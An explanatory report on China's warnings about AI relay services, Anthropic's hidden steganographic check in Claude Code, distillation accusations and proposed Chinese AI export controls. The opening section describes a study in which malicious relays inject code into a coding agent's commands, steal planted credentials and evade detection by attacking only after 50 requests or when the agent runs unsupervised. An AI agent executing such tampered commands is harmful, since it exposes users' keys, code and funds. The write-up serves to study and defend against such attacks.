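**Backdoors.** The ministry wrote that criminals may use a relay to plant malicious code on a user's device, steal account keys and cloud credentials, or install remote-control software. Liu et al. (2026) had studied such attacks two months earlier in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 paid relays from online shops including Taobao and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the researchers ran a coding agent through each relay in a closed environment, let it carry out every command that came back and watched what happened.

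One paid relay and eight free ones, about 2% of the sample, inserted malicious code into the commands, as Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* also reports. The researchers had planted fake cloud credentials, and 17 of the free relays used them. Another emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the researchers had deliberately exposed.

Two of the nine relays that inserted code tried to avoid detection. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the agent was working without human approval on projects in either of two programming languages. A short test would miss both, so the true share of malicious relays may be higher than 2%. However, most of the relays were free, and a company that pays an established relay may face a lower risk. The study confirms that relays steal credentials and tamper with commands. It did not find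 the long-term surveillance of users' devices that the ministry also described, and the ministry gave no example.

**Transfers abroad.** The ministry's last warning was that some relays send users' data to foreign servers without the legally required security assessment, which could expose personal information, trade secrets and even state secrets. A request to an American model normally has to leave China, so the transfer itself hardly needs proof. Whether it breaks the law depends on what the data is and how much of it there is. Neither the ministry nor Chen, in September, described a state secret that had leaked this way. A genuine case might be classified, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that there are none. This secrecy also makes leaked state secrets, the most serious harm in the notice, the hardest for outsiders to check.

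### Advice that is hard to follow

The ministry told users to choose relays that have official authorisation and to avoid any without a clear origin, operating licence or safeguards. It also advised them to remove personal details and sensitive project material before sending anything, change their keys regularly and turn off unnecessary functions such as data sharing. If they notice strange charges or a suspended account, the ministry said, they should stop using the service, change their keys, scan for viruses and keep the evidence. Anyone who suspects that a relay is stealing state secrets can call the ministry's hotline, 12339.

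This is sensible advice for someone who uses a relay to switch between Chinese models. It helps much less with Claude, because Anthropic doesn't authorise anyone to sell its models in mainland China. Users who followed the first piece of advice literally would have to give up Claude, but the ministry did not tell them to.

Removing sensitive material is also harder with a coding agent than with a chatbot. Someone who wants help with a letter can take out the names, but the carmaker's programmer can't take out the battery software, because that is what needs fixing. As a partial remedy, Huxiu suggests keeping passwords away from the model. The agent would get a temporary reference instead, and separate software on the company's side would look up the real password when needed. This would have protected the companies in Shou's data from intruders, though the relay could still have read their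 code.

### Leaks without a relay

Relays are only one way for an AI tool to expose information. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found an open database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It contained millions of lines of logs, including chat histories and keys, according to NSFOCUS's *The Invisible Battlefield Behind LLM Security Crisis*. This case is easier to trust than Shou's because an outside company found and disclosed the fault. It also counts against the view that Chinese models are the safe choice. A company that uses a domestic model avoids an illegal transfer abroad, but the developer may still store its data insecurely.

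In July 2026, people found that they could use Google to search for conversations that Claude users had shared by link. Leiphone, a Chinese technology site, reported that the chats included identity details and private cryptocurrency keys. The users had pressed a share button, perhaps without realising that search engines could find the chats. The case involved no hacker or middleman and has no particular connection with Chinese data.

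### The CAC campaign

The CAC is responsible for regulating relays. On 30 April 2026, it announced a four-month national campaign against what it called "chaos" in AI applications. The campaign aimed to regulate AI services, promote the industry's healthy development and protect citizens' rights, according to the Party-run newspaper Global Times. In June, the CAC opened a special channel for the public to report offenders.

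The campaign covered AI services that had skipped the mandatory filing, which gave the CAC grounds to act against most relays, but it is unclear whether relays were a priority. The MSS mentioned the campaign in its notice only as a sign that the government was improving its regulation of AI, and did not claim that the CAC was pursuing relays in particular. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) interprets the notice as a sign that Beijing is widening its attention from AI developers to the services between them and their users. That is a fair reading of the ministry's interest, but the notice was a warning on WeChat and did not itself shut down any relays.

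Before the campaign, officials mostly left small relays alone. Qian wrote in May that the government was "not today especially motivated" to stop Chinese developers from using advanced American models, and that running a relay became riskier as the business grew. In June, China Newsweek asked whether the grey market was coming to an end. The campaign was due to finish at the end of August, and Team Cymru's count of more than 80,000 servers appeared three weeks later. The count may have risen because the company got better at finding relays, not because the market grew, but it is still hard to reconcile with a successful crackdown.

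### Why developers keep using them

Developers choose a model partly for its quality. Someone who uses a coding agent all day quickly notices when a weaker model needs more attempts to fix the same fault. The risk that a stranger might copy the code is much less visible, and the employer may bear it. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes Chinese developers looking for the cheapest access to American models regardless of the trade-offs, while companies elsewhere adopt Chinese models to save money.

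The low prices also weaken one of the main reasons to choose a Chinese model. According to *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the most reputable relays charged $7.50 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost $4.20. These are one author's unverified figures. If they are roughly right, a developer could use one of Anthropic's strongest models for less than twice the price of a domestic one. Relays would then hurt the Chinese AI companies that the government wants to support, which would give economic officials their own reason to act against the relays.

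Some developers have responded to the privacy risk by building their own relays and publishing instructions for others. Huxiu advises companies to run their own gateway, which would check each request for secrets and require approval for dangerous commands. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running relays inside protected hardware that even the operator can't look into. An operator who makes money from the logs has little reason to install it, so this would mainly suit operators who are already honest. These measures protect users from the middleman, but an American company still receives the code.

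## The Claude Code warning of July 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic hid a check in Claude Code, its coding agent, to find out who was using its models through relays. In July a vulnerability database run by a Chinese ministry warned the public that the program contained a "security backdoor". The Ministry of State Security (MSS) had warned about dishonest middlemen a month earlier, but the July accusation was against the American developer itself.

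### A message hidden in the date

Claude Code normally sends its requests straight to Anthropic, but users can change one setting to send them elsewhere, such as to a company's internal gateway or a relay. The versions with the hidden check read this setting while preparing the background text that goes to the model with each task.

Thereallo (2026) inspected the program for privacy reasons and published the relevant code in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*. The check stopped if the address was Anthropic's own. Otherwise, the program compared it with a list of web domains and a list of keywords. A second analysis, *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* (Schmalbach, 2026), counted 147 domains, including those of Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and many apparent resellers of Claude. One entry, "cn", matched every address ending in China's national domain.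 The 11 keywords, such as "deepseek" and "moonshot", mostly referred to Chinese AI developers and their services. The program also checked whether the computer was set to the Shanghai or Urumqi time zone.

It then hid the result in a sentence that told the model the date. The apostrophe in "Today's" was one of four characters that look almost the same, and the choice of character showed whether the address matched the domain list, a keyword, both or neither. Slashes instead of hyphens in the date meant the computer was set to mainland Chinese time. Hiding a message inside ordinary text like this is a form of steganography.

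If the carmaker's programmer was in Shanghai and used one of the relays on the list, the request would have contained a curly apostrophe and the date 2026/06/30. The programmer would have seen nothing unusual. The hidden message had only eight possible values.

The check was also narrower than some reports suggested. Schmalbach found that it did not look up the computer's public internet address or detect a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from. It would have missed a programmer in Shanghai who used a VPN to reach Anthropic's normal address, but caught one in Berlin whose employer's gateway had an address ending in ".cn".

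The relay received the marked request first, and Anthropic could read the mark only if the relay forwarded the text unchanged. Schmalbach did not capture live traffic, so he did not confirm how often that happened.

### From a Reddit post to an official warning

A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 was the first to expose the check, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. HK01's *中國工信部稱AI編程工具Claude模型存在安全後門隱患 危害嚴重* dates the post to 30 June. The check had been in the program since version 2.1.91 came out on 2 April. Anthropic did not mention it in that version's release notes. It had also scrambled the two lists, so a simple text search would not find them, but anyone who examined the code still could.

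Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, soon confirmed the discovery on X. He described the check as an experiment "meant to prevent account abuse from unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation". He said the team had since introduced stronger measures and would remove the check in the next day's release. Shihipar dated the experiment to March, but Schmalbach found the check in version 2.1.91 and only an ordinary date line in version 2.1.90. Anthropic may have started work on the check in March and released it in April.

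Alibaba acted before the government did. By 3 July it had put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software and told employees they could not use it at work from 10 July. HK01 reports that Alibaba recommended its own coding tool, Qoder, instead.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVDB) published its warning on Wednesday 8 July. The Chinese text, which appears in TMTPost's *工信部发布关于防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示*, is a few sentences long. The NVDB said Claude Code had a built-in monitoring mechanism that sent sensitive information, such as users' region and identity identifiers, to a remote server without their consent. It called the danger serious and listed versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 as affected. It also said it had recently detected the problem itself, although developers had published the details eight days earlier and Anthropic had already promised a fix.

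The NVDB advised organisations to check their computers at once and either uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code. It also advised them to control and monitor outside connections from programming tools on their core business networks. World Journal's *中國工信部：Claude有「後門」隱患 全面排查、立即卸載* at one point calls these steps a demand, but the NVDB wrote "advise" (建议). The notice was a risk alert and did not ban Claude Code.

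Anthropic replied that people in China were not supposed to be using the product (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*).

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs the NVDB, whose Chinese name describes it as the ministry's platform for sharing information on cybersecurity threats and vulnerabilities. It is easy to confuse with the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD), which is linked to the MSS. On 31 March, CNNVD's *Claude Code 安全漏洞* (2026) listed a different problem in Claude Code, an ordinary software flaw that could let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater privileges. The July warning came from the ministry that promotes China's AI industry, so it is not evidence of the MSS's view of Claude Code.

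### Was it a backdoor?

In security engineering, a backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal access controls, such as a secret password that lets anyone who knows it into every router of a certain model. The check in Claude Code could send out a small signal, but it gave nobody access to a computer, and the published code shows no way for it to receive commands or fetch files.

The two developers who analysed the code avoided the term. Schmalbach wrote that he would not call the feature proven spyware and preferred "covert route fingerprinting". Thereallo thought it was not malicious but was a strange choice for a tool that requires so much trust.

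The evidence supports some parts of the NVDB's charge better than others. The program monitored certain users, and Anthropic neither told them nor asked for their consent. It collected information about their region only loosely, because a computer's time zone setting doesn't reliably show where its user is. A Chinese engineer visiting Paris might leave a laptop on Shanghai time, and a programmer in Shanghai could avoid detection by changing the clock settings.

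The NVDB's claim about identity identifiers is weaker. A match with the lists might point to a company or a reseller, but not to a person. Thereallo's extract shows that Claude Code could also add the user's email address to the same background text. The NVDB did not explain which information it meant. If it meant the email address, it was right that an identifier could leave the computer, but the program added the address in plain words, not through the hidden check.

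The warning's description of the danger as serious depends mostly on what Anthropic could do in future. LegitMichel777 pointed out that Claude Code can read a user's files and run commands, so hidden functions could allow remote control or data theft. Nobody has shown that this check did either. The concern is still reasonable, because Anthropic had put undisclosed code on users' computers and nobody exposed it for three months.

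The NVDB recommended a newer program from Anthropic, which would be odd if its staff believed the company had built a "backdoor", or secret way, into Chinese computers. In ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026), Jeff Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, suggests that the NVDB gave this advice because it knew developers might be unwilling to give up the tool.

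Anthropic had not published a technical account of the experiment, according to *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, an article on the blog of the security company Penligent. It is therefore unclear how many requests carried a mark, whether Anthropic closed accounts because of one, or how long it kept the results.

### The dispute over distillation

Developers often distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, which is uncontroversial. Anthropic objects when competitors distil Claude's answers into their own models without permission, which breaks its terms of service. It gave its most detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. It accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges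 with Claude.

In a June letter to American senators and White House officials, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reports that the campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. It ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

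| Company | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | What Anthropic says the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, agents, long tasks |

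The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how useful they were for training. DeepSeek had the fewest, but Anthropic says the company asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers step by step. A developer can train a model directly on such text. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which gives a model in training a score to improve on. Anthropic says DeepSeek sometimes asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and Party leaders, probably so that its models would learn to avoid those subjects.

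Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It linked some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This would be strange for ordinary customers spread over thousands of accounts. But outsiders can't check these findings, because Anthropic published a summary without the account records.

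Distillation is particularly hard to separate from ordinary use in the Alibaba case. The figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a coding agent can make while fixing one bug. Anthropic also says that relay networks mix distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The ban on Claude suggests that some of Alibaba's programmers used it for everyday work. Published reports on the letter don't explain how Anthropic told the two apart, though it may have used the content of the prompts, as it did in February.

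Other Americans have made similar accusations. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. The White House accused Chinese developers of distillation in April 2026, and American agencies issued an advisory about it in September. China has denied the accusation. Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter.

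Anthropic also had political reasons to publicise the problem. It supports American controls on chip exports, and in February it argued that distillation made Chinese developers look less dependent on American technology than they were. In June it asked Congress to close loopholes in the chip controls and penalise the laboratories responsible for distillation. Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim were planning an amendment to blacklist or sanction Chinese companies that improperly used American models' outputs for training. Anthropic's interest in such laws is a reason to want independent confirmation of its figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

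Anthropic's position on copying is awkward too. Music publishers are suing it for using song lyrics to train Claude without a licence, and one of their claims seeks more than $3 billion. Anthropic argues that this was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. A court could accept that argument and still hold that distillation broke a contract, since Anthropic's customers agree to its terms. But Chinese developers can reasonably ask why a company that trained on other people's work without permission should object when they do the same.

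### A security measure that is also a leak

Anthropic and the NVDB could both describe the code accurately because they were protecting different things. Anthropic wanted to keep its models' abilities from competitors and its service from unauthorised resellers. The NVDB was concerned about information leaving Chinese computers. A mark showing where a request came from helped Anthropic protect its models and service, but it also sent information out of Chinese computers, which the NVDB was trying to prevent.

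The secrecy was meant to keep the check working, since a reseller who knew about it could defeat it by using a new address or changing the time zone. But the secrecy also meant that users could not consent. Schmalbach suggests a compromise in which Anthropic would disclose that prompts might contain information about their route. This disclosure would have told users what kind of information the program collected without publishing the lists. It would also have led resellers to look for the mark, but they found out about it within three months anyway.

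Anthropic replied that Chinese users were never authorised, which explains why it was looking for them but not why it hid the check from everyone else who installed the program, including legitimate customers whose gateways the check might classify. Thereallo thinks the check mostly penalised ordinary developers with unusual setups, since a serious opponent could easily avoid it.

The check was also better suited to finding resellers than to stopping distillation. A laboratory that wants millions of answers can send its questions with its own software, and those requests would not contain Claude Code's date line. The check was active throughout the Alibaba campaign, which Anthropic called the largest of its kind so far, but did not prevent it. The marks may have helped Anthropic trace some of the accounts.

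The hidden mark also revealed much less about a Chinese company than the rest of the request did. Upgrading removes the altered punctuation, but the carmaker's battery software still goes to Anthropic. The NVDB's advice to restrict outside connections would do more to prevent this larger leak, although following it strictly might stop Claude Code from working.

### The workplace bans

Reports differ on what Alibaba's ban covered. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* and HK01 mention only Claude Code, while World Journal writes that the ban covered all of Anthropic's products. Alibaba cited security, and it had grounds for concern because one of its own domains was on the hidden list. It also had a competing product to promote, and Anthropic had accused it of distillation only weeks before, so any one of these three reasons could have been enough to prompt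 the ban.

Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool* mentioned Alibaba's ban alongside the NVDB's warning. Alibaba appears to be the only company publicly named as having banned Claude Code because of the hidden check, and no state body is known to have announced a ban of its own. Others may have banned it privately, since companies and ministries don't usually publish their lists of forbidden software. On 3 July a user of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, predicted that every mainstream technology company in China would ban Claude Code by the following Monday. Ding calls this overblown and notes that not all Chinese companies have done so.

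According to the same Zhihu user, a formal ban would be awkward because companies that could not buy Claude Code officially had let employees get it through personal subscriptions, relays or friends, and had sometimes reimbursed them. HK01 reports that Ant Group, Alibaba's financial technology affiliate, once gave staff Claude business accounts through a Singapore entity. Anthropic's September 2025 restrictions on Chinese-owned companies abroad were meant to close such routes.

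A ban on installing Claude Code does not necessarily end the use of Claude. A reader of Ding's newsletter wrote that Alibaba employees had told him about an internal platform where they could give Claude tasks in a cloud workspace, away from their own computers, but that many people used Claude Code directly because it was more convenient. This account is second-hand and unconfirmed, and it is unclear from it whether the platform stayed open after 10 July. If it did, Alibaba was restricting what Claude could reach on employees' computers while still sending some of its work to an American model.

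## Controls on Chinese models and know-how leaving the country

Officials warned about Chinese information reaching American companies through relay services and Claude Code. They were also trying to keep Chinese models, and the expertise behind them, from leaving the country. Their broadest step was Announcement 48, which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry (MOST) issued on 16 October 2026. The ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and ordered companies to start registering exports of them immediately.

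### From travel advice to export controls

China has controlled some AI exports since August 2020, when MOFCOM and MOST added AI technology for interactive interfaces and for personalised recommendations based on data analysis to the export catalogue. Exporting either one still requires a licence, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*, a guide by Chinese lawyers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that in 2020 the first Trump administration was threatening to ban TikTok unless it sold its American assets. The new entries gave Beijing a say in whether TikTok's recommendation algorithm could go to an American buyer.

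A catalogue of controlled technologies does little to stop an engineer from describing a training method to someone abroad. In late February 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive and use the case in negotiations. In March, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources and described private instructions, so it is hard to know how many people were affected or whether a single agency issued the instructions.

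In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI-agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) reviewed the deal, and the planning ministry (NDRC) then led a security review that ended with the deal being reversed, despite Manus's move. The law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) dates a more assertive and public phase of these reviews from a prohibition in April 2026. The firm expects scrutiny even of deals between offshore companies, and of "acqui-hires", in which the buyer mainly wants the staff.

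In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The restrictions were later lifted, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). A Shenzhen city agency reported both steps in its trade bulletins, calling the measure a ban on 22 June and an export control order on 6 July, which both sound stricter than a request. The episode changed little for users in China, whom Anthropic already excluded, but it showed that a government could control the use of a model even if the weights stayed on the developer's servers.

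By July MOFCOM was discussing its own controls with Chinese companies. The Financial Times reported the talks on 21 July. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) among the companies consulted. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* reports that the proposals could have limited foreign access to training data as well as model weights. They could also have restricted the overseas production of Chinese-designed chips and tightened scrutiny of acquisitions.

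The October draft is less strict on some of these points. MOFCOM would let companies send chip designs abroad for manufacture under an automatic licence, and the AI entries would control some models because of their training data but would not control training data in general. MOFCOM said in written answers to reporters about the draft that it had listened to the main companies. IT Home's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the answers in full. The changes since July are consistent with successful lobbying, although the ministry may never have favoured the stricter options.

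### What is in force and what is still a draft

Announcement 48 contains a proposal and an order. The proposal would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Six of the AI entries would ban exports and 17 would require a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. MOFCOM took comments until 15 November. There was no sign of a final catalogue by early December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the text as a consultation draft on 3 December.

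The order has applied since 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses technology in China for use abroad. It must also register before a foreign party becomes the technology's owner or "actual controller". MOFCOM can add other cases that require registration. The requirement covers exports that a company had begun but not finished on 16 October, so a long-running licensing contract may need registration too.

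Registration requires a filing but not approval, as The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) stresses, and exporters decide whether their own technology is on the list. For now, a company could therefore register and then export something that MOFCOM proposes to ban, provided no existing rule forbids it, though registering would warn officials in advance. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the Foreign Trade Law lets MOFCOM temporarily ban exports outside the catalogue with the State Council's approval.

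ChinaTalk finds no precedent for a registration system announced together with draft entries, and concludes that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The form covers who will receive and use the technology, for what purpose, and how secret it is. It also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases or code that a company shares with its own foreign subsidiaries.

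ChinaTalk also argues that the rule on foreign control effectively codifies the Manus case, and that future deals of this kind would need an export licence even if the company had moved abroad. This may go too far, because the registration duty concerns technology in China. A company that had moved its code and staff to Singapore before October could argue that it had nothing left to register. The National Law Review adds that MOFCOM has not defined "actual controller" or addressed a common structure in which an offshore company controls a Chinese business through contracts.

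A licence would be a heavier burden than registration. Existing law requires two steps, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Before starting substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer, a company must get a letter of intent from the local commerce and science authorities, who have 30 working days to decide. After signing a contract, it must apply for the licence, which takes up to 15 more working days, and the contract has no effect until the licence is issued. The official reviews alone could take about nine weeks, during which a competitor might release a better model.

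### Three tests for a large model

MOFCOM proposes to restrict the "core technology" of the most advanced large models. This includes their weights, key checkpoints saved during training, source code and architecture, as well as methods for training them or running them faster. A developer could therefore need a licence to share a training method even if the model stayed in China. A model counts as advanced if it meets any one of three tests:

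- Compute: training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.
- Size: the model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Ranking: the model is in the world's top ten on certain public evaluations at the time of export.

A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times combines the size and ranking tests with the rule on important data, as if a model had to meet both. Jincheng Tongda & Neal and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) treats them as separate grounds for requiring a licence. On that reading, a model trained entirely on public text could still need one.

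The compute threshold comes from the United States, where President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order and California later adopted it for its AI safety law. No Chinese model released so far would reach it. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest training runs for these models used about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

The size test catches more models because of how Chinese developers save computing power. Many use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only a small part of the model processes each token. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used in training as six times the number of *active* parameters times the number of training tokens. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. By this rule, the model would reach 10^26 operations only after about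 175 trillion tokens of training. A model of the same size that used all its parameters on every token would reach that level after about 7 trillion.

ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: this one, Qwen 3.8 Max, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above 1 trillion, so their next releases could exceed 2 trillion. Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The threshold will cover more models every year unless MOFCOM raises it. The ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

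The ranking test is the vaguest. MOFCOM would count results from "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms in China and abroad, but names none of them. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised ability, the number of requests it handles worldwide, its safety, its training efficiency, or something else. A developer could therefore need a licence because its model ranked highly for safety.

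### Kimi K3 and a smaller model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to People's Daily Online's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), which in July called it the world's largest open-source model. That is 40% above the size threshold, and meeting one test is enough. K3 probably doesn't meet the compute test, given Epoch AI's estimates, and it may or may not be in a relevant top ten.

Moonshot would still not need a licence for K3's published weights, because MOFCOM would exclude AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The controls would cover K3's unpublished checkpoints and training code. If Moonshot trained an improved version, its weights would not be public yet, so the company would have to comply with the export rules before releasing them.

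A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, trained with 2×10^25 operations, would be at a fifth of the compute threshold and half of the size threshold, so it could be covered only by the ranking test. If it ranked fourteenth in the world for overall performance but was so cheap that it ranked sixth by number of requests on a large platform, its developer would probably need a licence to send the weights to a foreign customer.

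That result could change quickly because it depends on the model's rank at the time of export. If five better-selling models appeared the next month, the same weights would drop to eleventh place and no longer need a licence. MOFCOM has not explained what happens if a model enters or leaves the top ten while officials are reviewing an application. Even a model that meets none of these tests might need a licence because of its training data or its abilities as an agent.

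### Models trained on sensitive data

MOFCOM would ban the export of large models that companies train on China's core data, the most strictly controlled legal category, and then offer as a service. Exporters would need a licence for models trained on important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the rule could apply even if none of the original data went abroad. For example, a company might train a model on restricted geological surveys and sell only the weights to a foreign mining firm. The weights might still contain much of what the model had learned about China's mineral deposits.

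There are two exceptions for important data. One covers data legally available to the public. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the data used. That data must also not substantially improve research into core technologies in its field, the developer must take security measures, and the model must not reproduce the data in its answers.

A limit of 0.1% still allows a large amount of important data because training sets are enormous. In a hypothetical set of 20 trillion tokens, the developer could use 20 billion tokens of important data, or 20 million pages at about 1,000 tokens a page. Those pages might include every geological survey the mining firm would want.

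The result also depends on how the developer measures the share. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe it only as the "proportion of important data used" (重要数据使用比例), without giving a unit. Suppose the 20 trillion tokens come from 10 billion documents, and 1 million of these are long surveys of 40,000 tokens each. The surveys would make up 0.2% of the tokens, twice the limit, but only 0.01% of the documents. Repeated data could also change the result. Surveys totalling 15 billion tokens would be under the limit if the developer counted them once, but over it if the developer trained the model on them three times and counted each pass.

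A developer could also train a general model on public text and then fine-tune it on 1 billion tokens of important data. These tokens would make up only 0.005% of the training data, but the developer would be using them specifically to teach the model what they contain. The condition about core technologies might cover this, but officials would have to judge how much the data had improved the model. The Ministry of State Security warned in its notice on data poisoning that even tiny shares of a training set can matter.

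Diluting the sensitive data with harmless text would be expensive. In the example with 40 billion tokens of surveys, the developer would have to double the training set to 40 trillion tokens to reduce the surveys' share to 0.1%. That would roughly double the cost of training, so arguing about the unit would be cheaper.

### Agents, cyber tools and the other entries

| Subject | Proposed ban | Proposed licence requirement |
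|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models trained on core data and offered as a service | Models trained on important data and offered as a service, with exceptions |
| Large models | None | Core technology of models that meet the compute, size or ranking test |
| Agents | High-performance agents meant mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Task planning, cooperation between agents, tool use and strategic decisions, above set thresholds |
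| Cyber tools | AI that generates and disguises malicious code and could attack such systems | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, above set benchmarks |
| Synthetic media | Verification systems used mainly to protect China's cross-border data, at least 95% accurate | Detection systems at least 98% accurate; steganography in video and images |
| Voice and language | None | Voiceprint recognition; translation of Chinese and minority languages |
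| Hardware | None | Advanced AI and memory chip design; methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

The proposed thresholds for agents cover the depth of task they can carry out, their accuracy and success rate, and how well they operate other software. A coding agent that met the thresholds would need an export licence. If its developer had built it mainly to run substations in China's power grid, MOFCOM would ban its export altogether. The ban may be partly meant to protect the grid, because such an agent would contain detailed knowledge of how the equipment works and where it is vulnerable.

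An agent's purpose is harder to establish than its accuracy. A developer could sell a substation agent as a general industrial tool that happens to work well on power grids. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to rely on product names or internal labels, because classification also depends on what a system can do and what its designers intended.

The difference between the two kinds of cyber tool is even smaller. A program that finds a flaw in a bank's software helps the bank fix it, but also shows an attacker where to start. MOFCOM would allow licensed exports of this technology because defenders need it, and ban AI that produces attack code and alters it to avoid detection. CAICT's tests showed that ordinary Chinese coding models can also write working attack code. Whether such a model would be banned depends on the thresholds, but it would be exempt from the AI controls if its weights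 were already public.

### Open weights, hosted services and overseas deployment

A company can offer the same model to foreigners in several ways, and MOFCOM would treat them differently depending on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. For example, a bank in Singapore might want to use Kimi K3's successor to help its customers before the model's weights are public.

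If the model ran on servers in China and the bank sent requests over the internet, MOFCOM would not count this as an export of the model, because the bank would receive answers but not the weights. The same applies to apps, websites and other online services. The American measure of June 2026, by contrast, restricted who could use two hosted models. China's rules on data and online services would still apply to the Chinese company, and the bank might prefer not to send its customers' financial records to China, for the same reasons that Chinese officials don't want sensitive documents on Anthropic's servers.

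Moonshot could instead install the model in its own data centre in Singapore. This would be an export because the weights would leave China, but Moonshot might qualify for an automatic licence because it would keep control of the weights. If the bank insisted on running the model on its own servers, Moonshot would hand over the weights and probably need an ordinary licence. It could not avoid this by remaining the legal owner of the model, since licensing a technology for use abroad is also an export.

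The Straits Times reports that Z.ai offers its models through Amazon Web Services. A server rented from Amazon is abroad but is not the Chinese company's own infrastructure, so it might not qualify for an automatic licence. This would matter less for a model whose weights anyone could already download.

Small models that run on a user's phone or laptop would also be outside the controls on large models. The National Law Review notes that MOFCOM has not defined "lightweight", which could mean a compressed model of a few billion parameters or something much larger. The Mondaq guide, written before the October draft, reports disagreement over whether each update to a model inside an exported machine is a new export. A carmaker that sold cars in Germany with a restricted model on board could face this question every month.

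Open-weight releases get the most generous terms, even though they spread a model's weights more widely than a sale would. Published models are exempt, and MOFCOM promises automatic licences for new open-source releases. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that such exports could go ahead once registered. The ministry says it wants to support an open-source ecosystem, which is consistent with Xi promoting open-source AI at the Shanghai conference in July.

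The National Law Review points out that the exemption covers only technology that is already public, so a first release would still need to go through this procedure. Even with an automatic licence, officials would learn of a release in advance, and they could later narrow the conditions for getting the licence. Foreign companies that have already downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it, but they can't be sure of getting the next version. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes this uncertainty for Indian businesses that use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

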